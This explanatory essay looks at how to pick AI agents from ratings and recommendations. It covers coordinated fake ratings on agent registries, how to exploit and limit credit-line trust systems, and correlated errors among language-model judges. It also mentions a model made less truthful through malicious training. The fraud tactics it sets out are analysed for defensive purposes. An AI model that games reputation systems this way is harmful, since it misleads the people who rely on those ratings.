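In a June 2026 study, Xiong and colleagues examined ERC-8004 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain, and Base. They collected every registration and rating from its launch on each chain, in late January or early February 2026, until 13 May. They also collected the linked files, transaction fees, and payments made in a form used by x402, a protocol that lets programs pay each other automatically.

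| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
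| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers by tracing where their money came from. A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to send it the first coins. The researchers recorded the first sender for each reviewer, then that sender's first sender, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same wallet, even across different blockchains. They excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as first senders because a contract may serve many unrelated people.

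Removing the flagged reviewers left most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no ratings. Another table in the paper lists the shares as 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%, which makes little difference to the conclusion.

On Ethereum, the flagged ratings were concentrated on the agents that clients were most likely to hire. They affected 81% of rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, compared with 26% of all rated agents. Among service-offering agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points. On Base, the flagged ratings affected nearly all rated agents, including thousands with no registration file. Much of that activity can't have been meant to win clients, because agents without a registration file don't advertise any service to hire them for.

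On Base, a thousand fake ratings would cost about $2.70, and one was usually enough to lift an agent's average above 90 out of 100. The typical agent with identifiable payments had received only about $0.70, but that was still 259 times the cost of one rating.

### What a shared source of money can show

A shared source of money suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. Two strangers who buy their first coins from the same exchange may receive them from the same wallet, and the paper doesn't mention excluding exchanges. A company may also fund its employees' wallets, and a platform may pay its users' first fees. Similarly, in Xiong and colleagues' registration data, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities and passed on 6,909 of them to different addresses, so a common origin doesn't always mean common control. The researchers call the groups "candidate"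 campaigns, and the percentages are better read as the share of reviewers that need a closer look than as the share that are fake.

The closer look makes some of the groups hard to explain innocently:

- On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder wrote 90 ratings of just three agents. Every reviewer rated every agent, more than three times on average, and 89% of the scores were 100.
- On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. They submitted 6,295 of them within 24 hours.
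- On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one then stopped making transactions. In 56 of the wallets, the sequence was identical, with eight transactions before the ten ratings and none after them.

The researchers use two measures to describe such groups. Fan-out is the number of different agents a group rates divided by its number of ratings. The repeat share is the proportion of ratings that reviewers give to agents they have already rated. The Ethereum group had a fan-out of 0.03 and a repeat share of 0.7, as one would expect from an effort to promote a few agents. A group that rates many agents once each would have a fan-out close to 1 and a repeat share of zero.

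Coordinated ratings can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. In the large BNB Smart Chain group, 73% of the ratings were 70, so a search for only perfect scores would have missed the group. On that chain, removing flagged ratings raised the median score of agents that also had unflagged ratings by about ten points.

Evidence of payment didn't help to identify real clients either. On every chain, at least 95% of ratings had no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, flagged reviewers submitted 92.6% of the ratings that did claim a payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. The registry doesn't check the claim, so a reviewer can enter anything. The researchers also looked for actual payments and found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made one of the kind x402 uses, though some of the others may have paid another way.

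These ratings come from supposed clients, and a client rates an agent after the work, while a recommender vouches for it beforehand. They are still the closest large-scale evidence on vouching between agents, because ratings and recommendations both let one account raise another's standing with strangers. The results probably apply more to free endorsements than to those backed by a deposit. They also don't show how common side payments are, since a bribed reviewer with its own money would look independent.

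Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting how much influence each funder or group of reviewers can have. If a marketplace counted each funder once, the 80 wallets on Base would share one vote. However, honest customers of the same exchange would also share one vote, and an owner that bought coins from ten exchanges would get ten. Requiring a verified payment to the rated agent would be harder to evade, though an owner can pay its own agent and get most of the money back. For a job of this size, the company with the 200 scripts can more easily ask each recommender to identify a legally responsible owner and then count the owners.

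### Trust as a limited amount of money

Even a good filter will miss some fake accounts, so it helps to limit what they can take. AgentValve (Zhang et al., October 2026) does this with credit lines between agents. Each credit line has a fixed capacity, the most that one agent trusts another with, and a buyer can split a payment over several chains of credit lines.

A payment reserves capacity on every link it crosses until the buyer reports on the work, so two buyers can't rely on the same unit of trust at the same time. What happens next depends on the report:

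- If the report is positive, the reserved capacity becomes free again, and the buyer's direct link to the seller grows by the amount of the payment.
- If it is neutral, or the buyer misses the deadline, the capacity becomes free again and nothing else changes.
- If it is negative, the reserved capacity is gone for good.

In the paper's example, a dishonest owner controls several identities, and only two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead to them from honest agents. The owner can create more identities and give the links between them a capacity of 1,000, but any payment from an honest buyer still has to cross one of the original two links, so honest buyers can have at most 20 at risk in total at any moment.

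Suppose three honest buyers deal with this group, in units of $100:

| Event | Free on link 1 | Free on link 2 | Reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Buyer 1 pays 8 over link 1 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Buyer 2 pays 10 over link 2 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Buyer 3 tries to pay 5, and the system refuses | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Buyer 1 reports a failure | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Buyer 2 reports a success | 2 | 10 | 0 |

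Buyer 2's report also adds 10 to its direct link with the seller. The total capacity leading into the dishonest group is now 2 + 10 + 10 = 22, slightly more than at the start, even though the group has just cheated someone out of 8. A dishonest seller can build capacity by doing some jobs well. AgentValve limits how much honest buyers can have at risk at once, but it doesn't limit their total losses over time, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

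Late failures make this worse. Suppose buyers must report within 30 days, but a broken tax script fails only after 90. Each month, the deadline passes without a complaint and the capacity becomes free again. The group could take 20 three times before anyone noticed the first failure. A longer deadline would prevent this, but honest sellers would also have to wait longer to reuse their capacity.

### Honest starting points

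A new network has no links, so AgentValve starts with a set of agents called TrustRoots, which hold the initial capacity. A new seller can buy a link from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. Extra identities bring no discount, because ten sellers that pay 1 each get the same total capacity as one seller that pays 10. A seller that bought 10 of capacity and then cheated a buyer out of 10 would only recover its fee.

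A new buyer can make its first payment through a TrustRoot that it has no link to. The payment needs free capacity only on the link from the TrustRoot to the seller.

The limit on losses therefore assumes that every TrustRoot is honest. Someone who owned both a TrustRoot and the fake sellers could inflate the links between them by paying themselves. New buyers would send their money through those links, and no honest agent's capacity would limit the amount. AgentValve lets whoever sets up the system choose the TrustRoots, which gives them a lot of power in a market that is supposed to run without a central operator.

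### What the AgentValve tests found

Zhang and colleagues built a prototype and ran it on a local copy of the Ethereum software. They based one test network on real payments between owners of registered agents from January to August 2026. This network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, and the researchers assumed that the buyer was satisfied with every payment. They then attached up to 10,000 fake identities to selected parts of this network and of an artificial one.

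With AgentValve, the amount of money at risk stayed the same however many identities the researchers added. They compared this with two simple policies, one that authorises payments according to an agent's number of positive ratings and one that uses the total value of its reported sales. Under both, 10,000 identities put 10,000 times as much money at risk as one did. The result confirms that the prototype enforces the limit, but it isn't surprising, because the researchers had already proved the limit and the two simple policies had no protection against fake identities.

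The tests were more informative about how the protection affects honest buyers. The researchers sampled 100 payments on the Ethereum-based network, none larger than the median link's capacity, about $12. The system admitted only half of them, even with up to eight chains of up to ten links each. Another 44 would have failed under any limits, because the network lacked the capacity between the buyer and the seller. A $5,000 migration is about 400 times the largest payment this sample allowed. In an artificial network with 8,192 agents and many more links, the system admitted all the sampled payments under the same limits, so the problem might shrink as a market grows.

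A dishonest buyer can also misuse negative reports by routing a payment through honest agents, receiving good work and then complaining. The complaint destroys capacity on every link in the chain. To get a link into the honest part of the network, the buyer first has to pay an honest seller and report a success. If chains can have at most H links, the attack can destroy at most H − 1 units of capacity between honest agents for each unit the attacker has paid them, or five units when the limit is six links. The damage reached this bound in an artificial worst case. The attacker also gets services for its money and might obtain a refund, so the real cost of an attack could be lower than the amount it paid.

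### Why a global score doesn't cap losses

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, also starts from a few trusted participants but uses trust differently. It gives each participant one score that everybody sees. The score is a weighted average of other participants' opinions, and the opinions of high-scoring participants count for more:

tⱼ = (1 − a) × Σᵢ tᵢcᵢⱼ + a × pⱼ

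Here tⱼ is the score of participant j, and cᵢⱼ is the share of participant i's trust that goes to j. The starting participants receive a fixed fraction, a, of all trust, and pⱼ is j's share of that fraction. The system repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. The scores add up to 1.

A group that vouches only for itself can do well under this rule. Suppose a is 0.1 and honest participants give 5% of their trust to a dishonest group. If the group passed all its trust back to honest participants, its members would together hold about 4% of the total score. If they give all their trust to each other, their share becomes

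(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 31%

Mutual vouching has multiplied the group's score by seven. Adding identities doesn't raise this total because they have to share it, so EigenTrust protects better than a plain count of ratings.

EigenTrust's scores still don't show how much money is safe to pay. A thousand buyers can see the same high score and each pay the same seller in the same hour, because one buyer's payment doesn't reduce the trust available to the others. With AgentValve, the first few payments would use up the capacity and the system would refuse the rest. But a global score can help the company rank candidates, while AgentValve's capacity shows only how much the company could lose through its existing links. Zhang and colleagues didn't include EigenTrust in their tests, so this comparison is based on how the two systems work, not on measurements.

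### How risk builds along a chain of vouches

If the company doesn't know any recommender that has worked with migration agents, it might know one that can vouch for another recommender, which in turn vouches for a candidate. But each additional recommender adds another chance for something to go wrong.

Suppose that 90% of the recommenders someone vouches for are honest and right about candidates 80% of the time. If one recommender in the chain is bad, everything after it is unreliable. The damage depends on whether bad recommenders are merely ignorant, so that the company ends up with a random candidate, or sell their vouches to weak candidates:

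| Recommenders the company knows only through a vouch | Success if bad ones guess | Success if bad ones sell vouches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 83.3% | 80.9% |
| 2 | 82.3% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 81.5% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 72.5% |

Uninformed recommenders do little harm even in a long chain, but two recommenders who sell their vouches are enough to bring a chain below the 80% threshold. With four, the company does worse than if it had picked a candidate at random.

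The calculation assumes that each recommender is a separate risk. If one owner controls the last three recommenders, they are all honest or all dishonest, and their vouches for each other add no information. Only the last vouch from an honest agent matters, just as only the links into the dishonest group matter in AgentValve.

Dividing the stake among the recommenders in a chain also weakens it. Suppose three recommenders divide the bonus of 20 and the deposit of 80 equally. If the last one colludes with a weak candidate, it expects to lose only 10 while the candidate gains 30, so the pair gains 20. The last recommender therefore needs the full stake. The others should each have their own stake in the recommender they vouch for, because otherwise they lose nothing by vouching carelessly. A three-step chain can then tie up three deposits for one migration, which is a good reason to prefer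 short chains.

The company also needs a way to break a chain of endorsements. Ethereum's *ERC-8107*, a proposed standard for vouching between agents, records endorsements and denials separately. Withdrawing an endorsement removes only that link, so the endorsed agent may still be reachable through someone else. A denial is stronger because it overrides other agents' endorsements in the issuer's own decisions. The company could use one to exclude a recommender that sold an endorsement, even if others still trust it. But a denial applies to a name, so the company would have to issue another if the same owner returned under a new name and found someone to endorse it.

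## Combine recommendations from agents with shared training

Suppose the company with the 200 scripts asks five recommenders about the vendor's agent, and all five approve it. None has a deal with the vendor or has communicated with the others. Their agreement may still provide little more evidence than a single opinion, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured this tendency mostly in models that answer questions, grade answers or rate job applicants, so we can only infer how strong it is among agents that recommend other agents.

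### Five opinions or one repeated

The five recommenders may be copies of one model with different prompts, or separate products built on the same base model. Even models from different developers were probably trained on many of the same web pages. If those pages describe an unsafe way of converting dates as standard practice, all five may approve an agent that uses it.

Agents with shared training can make the same errors without any motive or any contact with each other, so the remedies for favouritism and collusion don't prevent this. Five copies of one model will misread the files in the same way, even if the files carry no names and each copy works in a separate session.

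In the running example, a candidate starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 of being strong, and each independent favourable judgement multiplies those odds by 4. Five independent favourable judgements raise the odds to 1.5 × 4⁵, or 1,536 to 1, which makes the candidate 99.9% likely to be strong. Five favourable judgements from copies of one recommender raise the odds only to 6 to 1, or 86%, the same as a single judgement.

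Most cases lie in between. The error correlation r measures how far two recommenders tend to be wrong about the same candidates:

r = [P(both wrong) − e₁e₂] / √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two recommenders' error rates. If each is wrong on 20% of candidates and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of candidates. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 13.6%, so when one makes a mistake, the other makes it too 68% of the time.

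The formula that discounted scripts from the same migration also gives the effective number of recommenders:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five recommenders with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.47, independent recommenders. Raising 4 to that power gives odds of about 7.7 to 1.

| Error correlation | Effective recommenders | Chance the candidate is strong | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
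| 0 | 5 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 98.6% | 89% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 92% | 87% |
| 1 | 1 | 86% | 84% |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.6, a hundred recommenders would count as fewer than 1.7.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so a measure of shared error has to exclude that agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

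They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to recommending. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences between their ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because any oddity in the human's ratings affects both models' measured errors.

The company can't use the wrong-answer measure for a verdict of "hire" or "reject", because two recommenders that are both wrong must then agree. Error consistency, an older measure, works for such verdicts. It compares how often two recommenders are right or wrong together (c_obs) with how often they would be by chance, given their accuracy (c_exp):

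k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two recommenders that are each right 80% of the time would match on 68% of candidates by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they match on 87.2%, k is (0.872 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.6. When both have the same error rate, k equals the correlation between their errors.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended error consistency into a measure called CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, not just their top choice. Two models that split 49–51 and 51–49 between two options therefore count as similar, although their top choices differ. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their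 mistakes overlapped, and harder questions explained little of this trend. The most accurate recommenders, which a company would most like to consult, therefore probably make the most similar errors.

### Different developers help only a little

A natural precaution is to consult recommenders built on models from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often than other pairs did, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy made a much larger difference on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often. Models from different companies can also be connected. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public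 link between them.

Work from 2026 points the same way for newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven families, mostly on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models solve problems themselves. These are the average error correlations:

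| | Same developer or family | Different developers or families |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Liu | 0.52 | 0.47 |

None of the differences exceeds 0.05. In Liu's data, repeated samples from one model had a correlation of 0.68, so a second answer adds more when it comes from a different model.

The most recent models in these studies were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 pairs of responses, the three were right about 92% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent judges. At that accuracy each model makes only about thirty mistakes, so the correlation estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.68.

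Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Keeping only the best judge from each model family reduced the effective number to 1.9. Rewording the prompt made no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation between judges from 0.39 to 0.46. People also dispute many of these questions, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 annotators. Even so, Kohli estimates that ten human labels were equivalent to between four and six independent ones.

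Agreement between models can still be useful. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, a vote among Liu's four models was right 70% of the time, while a vote among 32 answers from one model was right 43% of the time. An open-ended mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that err tend to give different ones, and the correct answer wins the vote. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on a set of mathematics problems but only 77% of the time on graduate-level science questions, where they more often shared a misconception. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently made some of the same errors on that science benchmark. All four models it compared got six of 46 questions wrong, though the sample is small.

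The company can get some of this advantage by showing its recommenders ten candidates and asking each to name the best, instead of asking whether to hire a particular one. Recommenders that are wrong may then name different candidates. The gain is limited, since the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard picked the same wrong option 42% of the time even with about ten options.

A larger gain in independence came from mixing strong and weak models. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Their different error rates explain part of this, because a judge that is wrong 11% of the time and one that is wrong 34% of the time can't have a correlation above about 0.5. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the effective number measures only independence,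 not how accurate each judge is. The mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different developers. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group did better, at 71% compared with 68%.

### What the formula leaves out

The 92% in the example is an approximation, because mistakes can be spread across candidates in different ways and still produce the same average correlation of 0.6.

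In one pattern, candidates vary in how misleading they are. Liu models this with a Beta distribution, the curve used earlier for reputation scores. For each problem it draws a probability p that a model is right, with average a and a spread that gives the chosen correlation:

p ~ Beta(ak, (1 − a)k), where k = 1/r − 1

In the other pattern, all five recommenders repeat one shared judgement for 60% of candidates and judge the rest independently. Applied to the running example, the two patterns give these chances that the candidate is strong:

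| How the errors arise | All five approve | Four of five approve |
|---|---|---|
| Effective-number formula | 92% | 84% |
| Some candidates are more misleading than others | 92% | 73% |
| Shared judgement for 60% of candidates | 88% | 99% |

(For a split vote, the formula row discounts the three net votes in favour in the same proportion as the five.)

The formula does fairly well when everyone agrees. With one dissenter, the answer could be 73% under the first pattern, because a dissent suggests that the candidate is one of the confusing ones, where even four approvals mean little. It could be 99% under the second, because a dissent proves that the recommenders were judging independently. The company can find out which pattern is closer to the truth by checking how often the majority was right in split verdicts in its test with known candidates.

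An average can also hide a group of recommenders that fail together. Hossain and colleagues created test cases in which judges that tend to favour an answer because of its position all chose wrongly. As these cases became more common, majority verdicts became less reliable, but the judges looked more independent because the correlation between their votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

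### When the recommender shares the candidate's blind spots

The recommender may also share training with the candidate. Suppose both run on the same base model, which tends to assume that tax years begin in January, but the company's tax year begins in April. The vendor's agent writes the wrong dates into the tax script. The partner firm's agent reads the script, makes the same assumption and finds nothing wrong.

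Hiding the vendor's name doesn't help, because the recommender isn't favouring anyone. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each answer. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the analysis allowed for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's wrong answers were.

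Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured what they call verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

In the running example, the equivalent figure for the recommender is 86% − 60%, or 26 points. The gain was generally largest when the checker and the author came from different model families, and smallest when a model checked its own work. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. For strong reasoning models, self-checking added almost nothing, possibly because they already check themselves as they work. So a recommender from a different model family than the candidate's seems worth having, even though using recommenders from different developers barely reduces the errors they share.

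Goel and colleagues found the same tendency in grading. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher scores, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. This is a correlation, and they note that proving similarity raises scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

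In Kim and colleagues' data, judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked down correct answers that they would have got wrong. So an outdated recommender may reject a better candidate because it can't recognise good work.

The effect on the running example can be large. Suppose half of weak candidates have a fault that the recommender shares, and it approves those as often as strong ones, 80% of the time. It still approves only 20% of the other weak candidates. Its approvals then include half of all weak candidates, and

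P(strong | favourable) = 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 71%

The chance of success falls from 84% to 78%, below the 80% threshold the company set with its bonus and deposit. Adding recommenders with the same blind spot can't raise it above the threshold. Even if they judge everything else independently and all approve the candidate, the chance that the candidate is strong never exceeds 75%, because they can't tell strong candidates from weak ones with the shared fault.

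*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) proves a general version of this limit. If a share α of claims is wrong, and a share c of those errors falls in a blind spot that all the critics share, adding more critics with that blind spot cannot bring the error rate below α × c. Reducing c requires something new, such as another source of evidence, a tool, a human expert or a model with independent training data.

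The company can check for this problem in its test with known candidates by including weak agents built on the recommender's own base model and weak agents built on other models, all under neutral codes. If the recommender approves far more of the weak agents that share its model, their names can't be the reason. Agents weakened by a small token budget are of little use in this check, because their failures come from rushed work rather than mistaken beliefs.

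### Peer prediction and what it rewards

Peer prediction pays a recommender when its verdict helps to predict another recommender's verdict on the same candidate. The company does not need to see the outcome, so the method also covers candidates that the company rejects.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. A separate model, which can be much weaker than the others, estimates how likely participant B's answer is, first without seeing participant A's answer and then after seeing it. Participant A receives

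log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

Suppose two independent recommenders, A and B, are each right 80% of the time. B approves 56% of candidates overall, but 71% of those that A approves. If payments are calculated with natural logarithms and multiplied by 100, A earns 24 when both approve and 37 when both reject, and loses 43 when they differ. After a favourable judgement, A expects to gain 5 by reporting it and to lose 20 by reporting the opposite. A recommender that approves everyone without looking loses 5 on average. The payment therefore discourages both lying and laziness without anyone having to measure the candidates.

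Recommenders earn the same reward, or a better one, when they share errors. In this table, the payments stay fixed while the relationship between the two recommenders changes. The last row assumes that 56% of candidates have good documentation and that documentation is unrelated to ability.

| The two recommenders | Average pay per verdict | Chance the candidate is strong if both approve |
|---|---|---|
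| Independent, each 80% accurate | 6 | 96% |
| Each 80% accurate, error correlation 0.6 | 20 | 89% |
| Copies, 80% accurate | 30 | 86% |
| Both approve any candidate with well-written documentation | 30 | 60% |

Pay rises as the recommendations become less informative. Adjusting the predictions to account for B always copying A makes this worse, more than doubling the average payment to 69, because A's verdict then predicts B's perfectly.

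Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating while everyone else is honest, and that no other equilibrium gives participants a higher reward on average. They assume that all participants hold the same beliefs about how their answers relate, though a large and varied pool of participants can approximately replace that assumption. Honesty here means reporting one's own judgement, so five recommenders with the same misconception about tax years can all be honest.

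Qiu and colleagues tested the method by retraining a model with 8 billion parameters that malicious training had made less truthful. The retraining restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the predictor had only 0.135 billion parameters. Shared errors evidently didn't stop the method from working on those questions, but they might on migrations. The company can limit the problem by mixing in candidates it has already measured and paying recommenders for those according to the candidates' true quality. If recommenders can't tell which candidates have been measured, they have a reason to look for ability as well as agreement.

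### Measure the overlap and discount it

The company can make a first estimate of the correlation between recommenders' errors from the forty verdicts it saved when testing each one. If two recommenders each misjudged eight of the forty candidates and their errors were independent, they would both misjudge the same candidate in 1.6 cases on average. An overlap of four or more would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the company should expect an overlap of about five.

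Forty candidates are enough to detect strong overlap, but not to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.6. The methods that Hossain and colleagues tested needed about 100 items with trusted answers, and Kohli's estimates stabilized at about 200. Five verdicts on each of forty candidates still give a sample of only forty. When Hossain and colleagues counted every vote as a separate observation, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each item once.

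Some of the overlap may come from the file rather than training. If all five recommenders read the same three trial results, they are all likely to recommend a weak agent that passed all three by luck, as one in eight weak agents will. The company should give each recommender results from different scripts. If the overlap persists, it probably comes from the models.

Next, the company should merge recommenders that add nothing to one another. If three of the five run on one model, it can count them as one, which leaves three opinions. With a correlation of 0.45, typical of models from different developers in the 2026 studies, those three count as only about 1.6 independent opinions. Their unanimous approval makes the candidate 93% likely to be strong, compared with 99% if they were independent.

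A less accurate recommender with different errors can be more useful than a better one that repeats the first. Suppose one 80% recommender has approved the candidate:

- A second 80% recommender with a correlation of 0.6 also approves. The chance that the candidate is strong rises from 86% to 89%.
- An independent recommender that is right only 65% of the time approves instead. The chance rises to 92%.

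The weaker recommender should still have less influence when the two disagree, because its favourable verdict multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9, compared with 4 for the better one.

More elaborate weighting has performed poorly. Kohli tried established methods for combining votes, some of which used the correct answers to set the weights. The stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. A method that used the correlations directly closed 21% on one dataset and did worse than a simple majority vote on another. On three of the four datasets, the best single judge beat every method. A company that has already tested its recommenders can reasonably default to relying mainly on the most accurate one.

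### Ask for evidence, then run a trial

A recommender that shares training with the others can still contribute a new fact. The company should ask each one to support its verdict with something that software can check, such as a script that produces the wrong total or a log entry that shows a skipped test. If one recommender finds a broken tax script, the company can rerun the script instead of counting votes.

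*VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why checking can help even when the same model did the original work. The checker can compare several attempts and examine where they differ, focus on one claim at a time, and look up a source or repeat a calculation. A copy that only rereads the file has none of these advantages. For the tax script, the recommender could look up the company's financial year instead of relying on its existing assumptions.

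When the recommenders' errors overlap heavily, the company learns more from a direct trial than from another opinion. The candidate in the next table has been approved by one 80% recommender and has an 84% chance of success. In the table, the company hires the candidate only if the extra check is also favourable, and otherwise keeps looking. The last column shows the gain on a $5,000 migration, before subtracting the cost of the check and any further search.

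| Extra check | Chance of success if favourable | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion from a copy | 84.3% | $0 |
| Second opinion, error correlation 0.6 | 85.6% | $66 |
| One trial script | 86.6% | $116 |
| Second opinion, independent | 88.4% | $206 |
| Three trial scripts | 88.9% | $230 |

One trial script is worth more than a second opinion that has a correlation of 0.6 with the first, and it probably costs less if software can compare the reports. Under the original bonus and deposit, a vouch costs the company about $210 on average, so even an independent second opinion barely covers its cost on a job of this size, though it makes more sense for a larger migration.

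A trial also helps after five recommenders have approved the candidate. A sixth favourable verdict with the same correlation would leave the candidate about 92% likely to be strong. A passed trial raises that probability to 95%, and a failed one lowers it to 70%. The company should choose a script for which the recommenders' shared assumptions could be wrong, such as one that depends on a tax year starting in April.
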